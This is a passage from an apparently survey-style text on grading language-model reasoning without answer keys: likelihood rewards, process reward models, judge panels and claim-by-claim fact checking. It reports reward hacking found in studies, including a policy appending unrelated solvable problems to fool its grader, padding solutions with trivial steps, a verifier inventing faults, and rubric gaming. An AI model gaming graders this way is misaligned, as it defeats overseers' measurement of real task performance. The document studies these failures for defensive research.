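Suppose the policy wrote two chains. After the first, the full sentence has a probability of 0.3 and "No" has a probability of 0.6. After the second, which argues for the opposite conclusion, those probabilities are 0.02 and 0.05. The sentence scores (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.05) / 0.32, or 0.57, even though exact matching would reject it. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.05 after the first chain and 0.9 after the second, "Yes" scores only 0.08.

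However, the scores measure association rather than meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the right answer to a counting problem is 14, and the policy's answers of 14, 13 and 94 scored 0.752, 0.313 and 0.00004. The answer 13 is wrong, and it probably scores well because the same reasoning chains often lead to both 13 and 14. A good answer that only unusual reasoning leads to would score badly for the same reason. Xiao and colleagues instead take the 0.313 as a sensible reflection of how close 13 is to 14.

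In *DARL*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to make longer answers depend less on the reference. They argue that methods such as RLPR overfit to its wording, and they add a bonus when the policy's own answer is somewhat less probable than the reference, up to a limit. The limit is wider when the model finds the reference probable, on the theory that a chain that leads to the reference will also lead to other good answers. Compared with RLPR, DARL gained an average of 1.3 points on six reasoning benchmarks and 9.5 points on seven others. Most of the improvement came from logic puzzles and programming. Writing, which was graded by a model, improved by only 3.35 points. The bonus doesn't check whether the different answer is good, and relies on the model's probabilities to distinguish new wording from a mistake.

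A likelihood reward's usefulness therefore depends on why the task has no checker. It works well for a question about library opening hours, where the answer is on record and the only difficulty is matching responses to it. For the landlord letter, it gives some guidance but favours the style of whoever wrote the reference. For the best man's speech, the reference would come from someone who finds the canoe story either hilarious or cruel, and the reward would train the policy to match that person's taste. The couple choosing a mortgage have no reference. If they used their bank's recommendation as one, the gains would show only which steps make that recommendation more likely.

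## Judging each step directly

The couple choosing a mortgage have neither an answer key nor a reference answer, but someone can still check their reasoning. Suppose a model writes, "The variable rate is one percentage point lower, so on a £200,000 loan it would save about £2,000 in the first year if rates don't change." A judge can check this today, ten years before anyone knows which mortgage was cheaper. Grading steps this way assesses validity directly and needs no rollouts. But the labels are only as accurate as the judge, so researchers have mostly worked on getting more reliable verdicts from judges that make mistakes.

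### Sixteen reviews of every solution

In ScalePRM (first posted as SPARK), Rahman and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A 32-billion-parameter judge then reviewed each solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer. In each review, it commented on every step and marked it correct or incorrect, and also gave an overall verdict. Each step's label was the majority of its 16 marks.

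Suppose 15 of the 16 reviews mark the first step as correct, 5 the second and 12 the third. The three steps are then labeled correct, incorrect and correct. A program randomly picks one review whose marks match all three labels, so the PRM learns from a single coherent review. The team trained the PRM on about 63,000 reviews, starting from the same model that wrote the solutions. One version of the PRM gives only the marks and the overall verdict, while the other explains each mark before giving it. The table shows the F1 scores of both versions on ProcessBench.

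| How the judge produced the labels | Marks only | Marks with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One review, revised after self-criticism | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| 16 reviews, majority on the overall verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| 16 reviews, majority on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Reviewing with the answer key | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Voting on each step worked slightly better than giving the judge the answer key. Rahman and colleagues explain that the key makes the judge focus on the outcome, so it passes flawed steps when the final answer is right and rejects sound steps when the answer is wrong. For example, a judge given the correct answer of twelve may miss the error in a step that claims there are two days in a day.

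However, the judge with the key appears to have reviewed each solution only once, and its F1 was 2.5 to 3.4 points higher than that of a single review without the key, so the table doesn't show that the key did any harm. The team reports no result for 16 reviews with the key, which might have done better still. The experiment does show that extra reviews can make up for a missing key. Even with a 14-billion-parameter judge, voting on each step gave a score of 65.1.

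The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the PRM that explains its marks, using only the PRM's overall verdict as the reward. The model averaged 47.4% accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the same model was trained with the answer key. The gap was similar when the team averaged 16 sampled answers per problem, and a reward based on coin flips brought no improvement. Training with the PRM that gives only marks resulted in 44.1% accuracy, even though that PRM has a higher F1.

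Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to the written reasons. The advantage over the answer key may also come from the judge's size, because labels from a 32-billion-parameter model can convey some of its mathematical knowledge, while a key contains only the answers.

Adding the step marks to training helped when the update ignored steps whose mark disagreed with the overall verdict, such as a step marked correct in a rejected solution. This raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks from 41.1% to 44.0%, but the method needed a penalty to stop the policy from padding its solutions with trivial steps.

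The policy also exploited the PRM in a cruder way. When the team didn't enforce a strict answer format, the policy learned to finish its attempt and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM gave these responses full marks, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. A correct solution to the wrong problem can pass a step-by-step check, so a grader also has to verify that the steps address the question.

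For tasks like the landlord letter, votes on steps are easier to count than votes on answers. Each verdict on a sentence is either "correct" or "incorrect", so a program can always tally sixteen of them, even though sixteen whole letters will all differ. Rahman and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics.

### Training on the model's own probabilities

The judge in ScalePRM writes out its verdicts. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, instead read them from a model's token probabilities. They show the model a solution with a plus sign after each correct step and a minus sign after the first wrong one. The score for the claim that the first error is at step *j* is

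S(j) = log p⁻ⱼ + Σₜ log p⁺ₜ, summing over the steps t before j

Here p⁺ₜ is the probability that the model writes a plus after step *t*, and p⁻ₜ is the probability that it writes a minus, with the two scaled to add up to 1. The score for the claim that the solution has no error is the sum of log p⁺ₜ over all steps.

The hall has 14 rows of 12 chairs, and 9 chairs are broken. A solution has the steps "There are 14 × 12 chairs", "14 × 12 = 158" and "158 − 9 = 149, so 149 people can sit down." Suppose the model gives a plus a probability of 0.9 after the first step, 0.3 after the second and 0.6 after the third. S(j) is the logarithm of the probability in the last column.

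| First error | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.11 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.16 |

Language models often judge better when they see several cases together, so the team puts about 13 solutions into one text, each with its proposed signs. The joint score is the average of the separate scores:

S(j₁, …, j_N) = (1/N) Σₙ S(jₙ)

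The model now computes each probability after reading the earlier solutions and their signs as examples. A set of labels scores well if each label seems plausible given the ones before it.

The PRM starts from the same 14-billion-parameter model that supplies the scores. For each solution, it outputs a probability for every possible position of the first error. During training, a program samples one position per solution from these probabilities, computes the joint score, and updates the PRM to make high-scoring positions more likely. A bonus for uncertainty keeps the probabilities from concentrating too early. The solutions came from PRM800K, without the human labels.

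A serious flaw of the joint score is that it can be very high when all the solutions get the same label. If a dozen solutions in a row have only plus signs, the model assigns high probability to more plus signs, whether or not the next solution is sound. The same happens if every solution has a minus after its first step. Majority voting has a similar flaw, since a policy that always answers 7 wins every vote.

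Gadetsky and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when more than about 75% of the labels in a batch are "wrong at the first step" or "no error". Changing this threshold made little difference in their tests. But with this penalty they assume that a fair share of solutions go wrong somewhere after the first step. That is reasonable for PRM800K, where most solutions have wrong answers, but a strong policy might produce batches in which nearly every solution is sound.

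On ProcessBench, the trained PRM had an average F1 of about 48, compared with about 37 for the original model scoring one solution at a time. That baseline is weak because the model has to choose a sign without writing any reasoning. Rahman and colleagues list a score of 52.2 for the same model when it writes a critique first, so the base model can find errors better than the unsupervised PRM trained from it.

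The PRM did better as a reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 47.3% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when trained with the answer key. The team also trained an otherwise identical PRM on PRM800K's human labels. With one 7-billion-parameter policy, training with that PRM collapsed within 50 updates, while training with the unsupervised PRM finished with no sign of reward exploitation. A different policy eventually exploited both PRMs. Gadetsky and colleagues cannot yet fully explain the difference.

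The two PRMs scored almost the same in best-of-8 selection, at 60.1% for the unsupervised one and 60.0% for the other. The eight published PRMs in the same comparison all scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test provides little evidence about the value of human labels.

### Checking the grader's criticisms

A grader can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, just as a solver can reach the right answer through a false step. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model, called the verifier, to grade mathematical proofs. The verifier lists the faults it finds and gives the whole proof a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). At first, its reward depended only on how close this score was to a mathematician's. If the mathematician gave a proof 0, the verifier could earn the full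 reward by also giving it 0, even if the faults it listed were invented.

The team therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults exist and justify the score. Mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's reviews to provide its training data. The verifier's reward then became

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_format is 1 if the review has the required format and 0 otherwise, R_score is 1 minus the distance from the mathematician's score, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the review. Because the terms multiply, an invented fault with a rating of 0 now earns nothing, even if the score is right. The average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. The quality figure is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from the same meta-verifier that supplied the reward.

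Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that this helps. In *AdvancedMathBench*, they trained a proof grader in two ways. When they rewarded only its verdicts, it scored 66.4 on 94 new proofs that experts had labelled. When they also rewarded its reasons, by comparing them with the experts', it scored 69.0, even though this score counts only the verdicts. The gain is small, and 94 proofs is a small sample.

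Shao and colleagues also used the meta-verifier to replace human labels. The verifier writes several reviews of each new proof. The meta-verifier then runs several checks on each review that reports a fault, and the majority result decides whether the criticism is valid. If enough of the reviews with the lowest score are upheld, the proof gets that score. If no criticism is upheld, the proof gets a perfect score of 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. This works because it is easier to check whether a particular gap exists than to search a proof for gaps. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks. Its obvious weakness is that a proof gets a perfect score if every review misses a flaw, and the next verifier then learns to accept that flaw.

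The model that writes the proofs must also review its own work. Its reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × review score)

If the proof deserves a 0, a well-argued review that gives it a 0 earns 0.24, while a review that calls it perfect earns nothing. The finished system wrote, reviewed and revised proofs, keeping the best. According to the mathematicians who assessed its proofs, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

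*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system built on this design. It scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal threshold, with official graders marking the proofs. The team dropped the reward for self-review and instead used two separate, specialized versions of the base model, which each judged a proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave full marks. The table shows how this rule and some alternatives did on 300 proofs.

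| Panel | Judgements required | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Version trained by reinforcement learning | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Version trained on worked examples | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The strict panel rejects four out of five correct proofs, and its Youden's index (1 minus the sum of the two error rates) is only 0.18, versus 0.46 for the base model. The panel still suits a search, because accepting a wrong proof ends the work on that problem, while rejecting a correct one only delays it. As a training reward, it would give the policy very little to learn from on hard problems. A jury of three other language models decided which proofs were correct, so the error rates leave out any mistakes that the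 panel and the jury share.

### Is judging easier than producing?

All these methods assume that a model can recognize a sound step more reliably than it can produce one. This is plausible for a derivation, where the solver has to search for an approach and the grader only has to follow it. It is less plausible for a factual claim such as "A disease usually takes longer and spares some species", which a grader can't judge without knowing as much about fish diseases as the writer did.

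Even for proofs, the advantage can be small. Kong and colleagues asked eleven models to judge 888 proofs of university-level theorems that mathematicians had already assessed. They counted a verdict only if the reasons for it agreed with the experts'. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest, at 65.1. It accepted 78.1% of the valid proofs but correctly rejected only 55.8% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for good reasons. The team chose proofs on which a judge had given inconsistent verdicts, so the models would probably do better on typical proofs.

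Kong and colleagues also compared how well the models write proofs with how well they judge them, using 31 doctoral-level problems. The rank correlation between the two abilities was only 0.21. Proving ability correlated more strongly with rejecting invalid proofs (0.78), but stronger provers also tended to reject more valid ones. In the full set, GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs 95 times, and in 94 of those cases it was too strict about details such as conventional omissions or notation.

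A judge that works well at the start of training may also give worse labels as the policy improves, because a stronger model's errors are harder to see. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. The same judge wrongly rejected 49% of the right responses to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest.

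### Nine judges, two votes

Taking several verdicts helps only if the judges make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far this holds for nine models from seven families. Each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label from 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so by the formula used earlier for correlated rollouts, the panel was worth

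9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to at most 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason before answering slightly increased the correlation.

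Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the crowd. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth even less, 1.99 votes, on a separate task with definite answers, choosing the better of two responses.

More accurate judges can still make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that three leading models from different companies each chose the better response 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent votes. A panel of eleven models that included weaker ones was worth 3.8, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second dataset,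 where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% accuracy compared with 68.0%. A developer therefore needs some trusted labels to find out which panel is better for a given task.

ScalePRM uses repeated reviews by a single model, which neither study measured. If the correlation between those reviews were also 0.39, the 16 reviews would be equivalent to 2.3 independent ones. The correlation could easily be higher, because the reviews differ only through random sampling. The rise in F1 from 63.9 to 67.5 shows that some errors differ between reviews. But as with votes on answers, adding reviews helps only on steps that the judge usually gets right. If most reviews accept the rule that only fish that lacked oxygen float, adding reviews won't change the verdict.

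The choice of judges can matter more than their number. In the Olympiad system, the version trained on worked examples accepted eight wrong proofs on its own. Adding the version trained by reinforcement learning eliminated six of these errors, while adding the base model eliminated only two. But one proof that relied on a false symmetry got full marks in all 24 judgements from the three models, although a counterexample refutes its conclusion. At the Olympiad itself, the system's panel and the separate jury both estimated a total of about 32 points, which was two too many. The excess came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where Moshkov and colleagues suspect a blind spot common to model graders.

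A checker that isn't a language model is less likely to share such a blind spot. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof language Lean to label each step in 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. Graders trained on these labels beat graders trained on PRM800K's human labels on four of five benchmarks. Some of the gain may come from training on proofs rather than from Lean's labels, because the team didn't train a grader on the same proofs with labels from a model judge. Lean can't determine whether a disease usually spares some species of fish, but the team suggests applying the same approach to open-ended tasks where an exact checker can verify some parts.

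## Breaking an argument into claims that can be checked separately

Most open-ended arguments mix statements that someone could look up with judgements that no record can settle. Suppose a model advises a town on its library:

"The library opened on Sundays during a trial last spring, and 400 people came each time. Only 200 come on Mondays, so opening on Sundays instead would serve more people. It would cost no more, since the library pays staff the same rate every day. The library should make the change."

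There is no answer key for whether the library should make the change, but the town has a visitor log and a staff contract. A grader can therefore split the paragraph into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to be judged true or false on their own, and check each one against the relevant evidence.

### From a paragraph to a list of claims

The grader first extracts the claims. The opening sentence contains two, that the trial took place and that 400 people came each time. A sentence like "Let me think about costs" contains none, so the procedure in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) sorts sentences by role and identifies which can be verified.

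The grader then restores the context each claim has lost. "It would cost no more" is unclear on its own, so it becomes "Opening on Sundays instead of Mondays would cost the library no more." If the grader drops "instead of Mondays", the claim is almost certainly false, because opening an extra day needs extra staff. *MedScore* (2025) lists lost conditions or modifiers among the common faults in splitting medical answers. *VetScore* (2026) inspected 120 passages from veterinary answers and found problems in 11, including five where the meaning had shifted slightly. Correcting these problems barely changed the scores.

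*DecMetrics* (2025) warns that restoring context can also introduce errors. A claim that carries all its context is also no longer very small. Splitting doesn't always help. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that the benefit varies with the length of the text and the strength of the checker. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion that guarantees a split preserves truth.

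Next, the grader links each claim to its premises, which are the sources or other claims it rests on. These links form a premise graph, in which arrows run from premises to conclusions. The grader compares some claims with a source and judges the others by whether their premises support them. The table shows made-up results and omits the undisputed claim that the trial took place.

| Claim | Rests on | Result |
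|---|---|---|
| 1. On each Sunday of the trial, 400 people visited. | Visitor log | False: 400 came on the first Sunday and about 150 on each later one |
| 2. On a typical Monday, 200 people visit. | Visitor log | True |
| 3. Opening on Sundays instead of Mondays would serve more people. | 1 and 2 | Follows, but claim 1 is false |
| 4. The library pays staff the same rate every day. | Staff contract | True |
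| 5. Opening on Sundays instead of Mondays would cost no more. | 4 | Doesn't follow: Sundays might need a security guard |
| 6. The library should open on Sundays instead of Mondays. | 3 and 5 | Rests on two claims that failed |

A program can detect some faults in a premise graph without any judgement, such as a circle in which claim 3 rests on claim 5 and claim 5 on claim 3. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, found that a language-model reviewer caught nearly all such structural faults but also flagged almost one in ten correct graphs. They recommend running exact checks first and leaving to people only what no other method can decide.

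### Scoring facts one at a time

Splitting text into claims became popular as a way to measure how much of a long answer is true. In 2023, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had language models write biographies and calculated

score = facts supported by Wikipedia / all facts in the biography

A whole sentence was too large a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Its biographies scored 58.3%.

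Using the score means assuming that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because these assumptions mostly hold for them. Equal weights are hard to defend for an argument, because an error in the Sunday attendance undermines the library's whole case, while an error in the date of the trial hardly matters.

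The score also doesn't penalize missing information, so a biography with one true fact gets 100%. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), released in 2024, checks facts with Google searches. Its accompanying benchmark combines precision with a form of recall measured against a target number of supported facts. According to *HalluLens* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but its combined score with a target of 64 facts was 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. The combined score rewards fuller answers, even if they omit the most important fact.

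Neither method was designed to check inferences. Wikipedia or a search engine might confirm how many people visited a library, but not that these visits justify opening on Sundays.

### Checking a claim against its premises

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) applies premise graphs to mathematics. It defines a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. A language model identifies these premises, and the best model tested found at least 96% of them on each of four problem sets. It sometimes included unnecessary steps, but this does less harm than missing a necessary one.

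A judge then checks the step's arithmetic separately and checks its logic against only the premises. Finally, a program follows the arrows and marks any valid step that depends on a wrong one as an "accumulation error". The table shows how often a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled steps correctly in grade-school solutions with wrong answers.

| What the judge sees | Sound steps | Steps with their own error | Valid steps with a false premise |
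|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Only what the check needs | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |

The large gain in the last column probably comes partly from the program, which traces the effects of a mistake so that the judge doesn't have to. The method also rejected more steps that were sound. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview. Two of the researchers inspected 71 samples and found problems with the error labels in five.

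A valid step with a false premise needs its own label because it requires a different repair from an invalid step. In the library argument, the claims that Sundays would serve more people and that they would cost no more both fail. To fix the first, the model has to reread the visitor log. The inference from the log was reasonable, and a grader that only marked the claim wrong would make the policy less likely to compare visitor numbers. To fix the second, the model has to consider costs other than pay, since the premise about pay is true.

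Marking the claim about visitors as correct would be no better, because a reader might rely on it. Such a claim fails the conditions of Goldman's full theory of justification but meets those of his weaker version, and a separate label records both results. Corrections also take little work with this label. If the town discovers that its log was incomplete and 400 people did come every Sunday, the grader can reinstate the claim without judging the inference again.

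*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls these "propagated errors" and introduces a method, ARES, to stop them from misleading the judge. Before judging each claim, ARES removes any earlier claims that failed. If the judge is unsure about a claim, ARES judges later claims over several rounds, keeps the uncertain claim in a share of them proportional to the judge's confidence, and averages the scores. Suppose the judge gives the claim about visitors a probability of 0.7. If the final recommendation has a probability of 0.9 with that claim and 0.1 without it, the recommendation scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

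The paper's statistical guarantee covers only sampling error. For a ten-step chain, 265 rounds put every score within 0.1 of its long-run average with 90% confidence, but that average still depends on the judge model's verdicts. The table gives F1 scores averaged over sound and unsound steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Test | ARES | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| PRMBench, mostly mathematics | 64.0 | 64.3 |
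| DeltaBench, long reasoning chains | 70.8 | 69.9 |
| Recipes with something removed | 63.3 | 58.9 |
| Artificial chains of rules | 90.3 | 62.8 |

Most of the advantage comes from the artificial chains, which the team built to contain propagated errors. In the natural data, such errors are less common and annotators didn't always mark them. ARES also assumes that someone has already split the text into claims and checked the starting facts. If the false figure of 400 visitors were one of those facts, ARES would use it to check later claims.

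*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) replaces part of the judge with a logic solver. A language model translates each step into formal logic, and the solver tests whether the step follows from what is already established. If it doesn't, the model looks for a missing premise in the source document or in common sense. For example, the library argument needs the premise "Staff pay is the only cost that depends on the day" to get from equal pay to equal cost. Writing this premise down makes the weakness easy to see, and a judge can then assess whether the premise is acceptable.

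The team tested VeriCoT on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reasoning. A chain passes if every step follows from consistent premises.

| Test | Chains that pass | Right answers among passes | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing the check is informative for the logic puzzles but adds little for the biomedical questions. In tax law, about five in six chains with right answers failed. Some may have contained bad reasoning, while others may have been sound but hard to translate. Feng and colleagues also point out that the translation may be wrong, which is a risk for checks in Lean too.

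When the model revised its failed chains using VeriCoT's feedback, the pass rate on logic puzzles rose to 60.1%, but accuracy fell to 74.1%. Some of the revisions may therefore have made the reasoning easier to formalize without making it better.

### Fifty checks at 98%

Even accurate checks will often flag an error in a sound argument if it contains many claims. If each check is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, a sound argument with 50 claims has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of passing every check.

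| Claims | 95% accuracy per check | 98% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 82% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 36% | 95% |
| 200 | Under 0.01% | 2% | 82% |

Long texts can easily reach the last row. *DeepFact* (2026) describes research reports with hundreds of verifiable statements, and settling one difficult statement can take hours. Even for short biographies from Perplexity AI, with about 41 facts each, two annotators in the FActScore study agreed on only 88% of the facts. At that rate, if disagreements were independent, they would agree on every fact in only 0.5% of biographies.

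If errors are independent, 64% of sound arguments fail at least one of the 50 checks, compared with 99% of arguments with one false claim, so failing at least one is weak evidence that an argument contains a false claim. If errors cluster in a few difficult arguments, more sound arguments will pass than the table shows.

Averaging the verdicts avoids these rejections but hides serious errors. A sound argument would score 98% on average and one with a single false claim about 96%, even if the conclusion depended entirely on that claim. With a premise graph, the grader can ignore claims that the conclusion doesn't depend on. If only 12 of the 50 matter, a sound argument passes every check 78% of the time.

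The grader can also recheck each claim that fails and reject it only if it fails again. If the two checks make independent errors, 98% of sound arguments would then pass, and the grader would still catch 96% of false claims. A model that reviews the same claim twice tends to repeat its mistakes, so the second check should use a different source or method where possible.

### Rules and sources as standards

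Checking inferences requires a standard for adequate support, and some professions have written one down. Medical reviewers who combine the results of clinical trials first assess each trial's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design distorted the result. To assess how a trial assigned patients to groups, reviewers answer questions set out in guidelines, such as whether the method was random and whether anyone could predict the next assignment. Fixed rules convert the answers into a verdict; for example, a non-random method means a high risk.

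In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer such questions in order. A program compared each answer with a stored one and rewarded matches. The model earned a further reward if its verdict matched the human reviewers' verdict.

| Training reward | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.9% |
| Step checks only | 40.2% |
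| Verdict only | 81.5% |
| Verdict, plus steps scored by a language model | 78.2% |
| Verdict, plus step checks | 87.9% |

Exact step checks gave better results than the verdict alone, but scores from a language model made the results worse. The training data came from Cochrane reviews. On trials from other reviews, the gain from exact checks was smaller, from 56.8% to 60.7%.

The method still depended on a known outcome. Pronesti and colleagues produced the stored answers used to check each step by showing a large language model the reviewers' verdict and asking it to justify that verdict step by step. Two master's students inspected 20 of the results and judged 96.7% of the labels correct. Training also achieved little when the reward did not include the verdict.

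Even when nobody has assessed a trial, a program can test whether the model's verdict follows from the model's own answers. The trained model passed this test 89.5% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an untrained model with 405 billion parameters. A model can pass the test even if it has misread the trial.

Factual claims also need a standard, because a claim can match its source and still be false. If a newspaper misreported that 400 people came every Sunday, the model could cite it accurately and still be wrong. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes a different failure, in which search tools retrieve papers that are on the right topic but don't support the claim. A checking prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) tells the checker to judge separately whether the cited source supports a claim and whether all the available evidence does. It also specifies that failure to obtain a source should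 not be counted as contradicting the claim.

In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to distinguish faithfulness from correctness. Annotators marked whether each of about 93,000 sentences was faithful to the supplied documents, and then whether it was correct. The model learned to judge faithfulness first, reason about what that implied, and then judge correctness. In the paper's opening example, a document says that *1984* came out in 1949, and an answer wrongly concludes that George Orwell wrote it that year. This may not be the best example, because the document doesn't support that conclusion, so the answer is unfaithful as well as incorrect.

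The reward model found wrong sentences with an F1 of 0.34, compared with 0.32 for a PRM trained on correctness alone. Further training by reinforcement learning raised the reward model's F1 only slightly. About 12% of the test sentences were wrong, so marking every sentence as wrong would have scored 0.22. Separating the two questions seems to help a little, but the model still had difficulty finding wrong sentences in everyday answers.

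### What separate checks miss

Suppose 400 people really did come every Sunday and the total cost would be the same. Every claim in the library argument would then pass, even though the argument doesn't mention that the town's only free job-search class meets in the library on Mondays. If the model did mention the class, checking each fact separately still wouldn't show whether the class matters more than 200 extra visitors.

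Because of the same gap, accurate claims can add up to a misleading report. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) points out that a report can present mixed evidence as decisive using only supported claims. For example, a model might accurately cite two towns where Sunday opening worked and ignore three where it failed. *SoK* notes that a logically sound claim can also mislead when readers infer more from it than the premises support.

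A grader who checks claims separately can also miss some contradictions. Suppose a plan states that the budget covers five days a week, that the library will stay open Monday to Friday, and that it will add Sundays. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) shows that dividing a set of claims into parts can hide an inconsistency, because each part can be consistent when the whole set isn't.

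A rubric, a list of criteria for the whole answer, can catch some of these problems. The library's rubric might give three points for considering who uses the library on Mondays, two for comparing total costs, and one for describing how certain the visitor figures are. An argument that ignored the job-search class could lose points even though all its claims were true.

But a rubric penalizes only the omissions its author anticipated, such as ignoring the Monday visitors. The weights also reflect a judgement about what matters. An argument that covers only the Monday visitors beats one that covers only the costs by three points to two, and swapping those weights would reverse the result.

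Rubrics also give a policy something new to exploit. It could add "Some people also use the library on Mondays" to every argument and earn three points from a lenient judge without changing its reasoning. The judge's errors also accumulate across criteria. If it marks each of six criteria with 90% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets all six right only 53% of the time.

Some evidence supports combining a grade for the whole answer with separate checks. Ma and colleagues trained a policy with their sentence-level reward model and a second model that compared whole answers, which is a simpler way to grade them than using a rubric. On 94 difficult questions, the original policy gave 48 answers with no incorrect sentences. That number rose to 50 with the sentence grades alone, 53 with the whole-answer grades alone and 59 with both. The policy trained on both also gave more useful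 answers, beating the original policy's answers 43 times, compared with 33 or 34 times for the policies trained on one kind of grade. However, GPT-4.1 judged both correctness and usefulness, so the results may partly reflect preferences that it shares with the models used in training.

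## How large a step should be

Before steps can be scored, a person, a program or the policy has to decide where each one ends, and the same text can get different scores depending on that decision. Ma and colleagues graded their answers sentence by sentence, which is one option. *TRACES* (2026) reviews the usual methods and finds no agreed definition of a step.

### Ways to cut a chain

Suppose a model counts the usable seats in a hall and writes three lines:

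"The hall has 14 rows of 12 chairs, so the total is:"

"14 × 12 = 168"

"Nine chairs are broken. That leaves 159."

Most PRMs split reasoning into steps at line breaks or similar markers, which a program can find instantly. Here the first step ends before it reaches a result. The second contains correct arithmetic, but a judge has to look back to see why the model multiplied. Zheng and colleagues warn in their survey that a PRM may penalize a valid partial step only because it was cut at an awkward place.

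Treating each sentence as a step suits factual text, where most sentences make a claim that someone can look up. It works less well for mathematics, where one step often takes several sentences. For example, a proof by contradiction may begin "Suppose there is a largest prime number." The assumption is false but belongs in the proof, and a judge who sees only that sentence can't tell whether it is a mistake.

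Another method cuts the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens. Li and colleagues used it in SWAP so that the boundaries wouldn't depend on words such as "wait" or "therefore". The cut might split the number 159, so that one piece ends at "That leaves 1" and the next starts with "59". This does little harm when a program measures how much the text so far raises the probability of a known answer, because the program can measure that at any point. But a judge can't tell whether "That leaves 1" is correct.

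*Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) also looks for points where the model's next word was uncertain, since these often mark decisions. To avoid tiny fragments, it requires a minimum distance between cuts and places them only at the ends of sentences. According to *TRACES*, cuts based on uncertainty often fall between equations. They also require the model's probabilities, which a grader with only the text can't see.

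### Self-contained chunks

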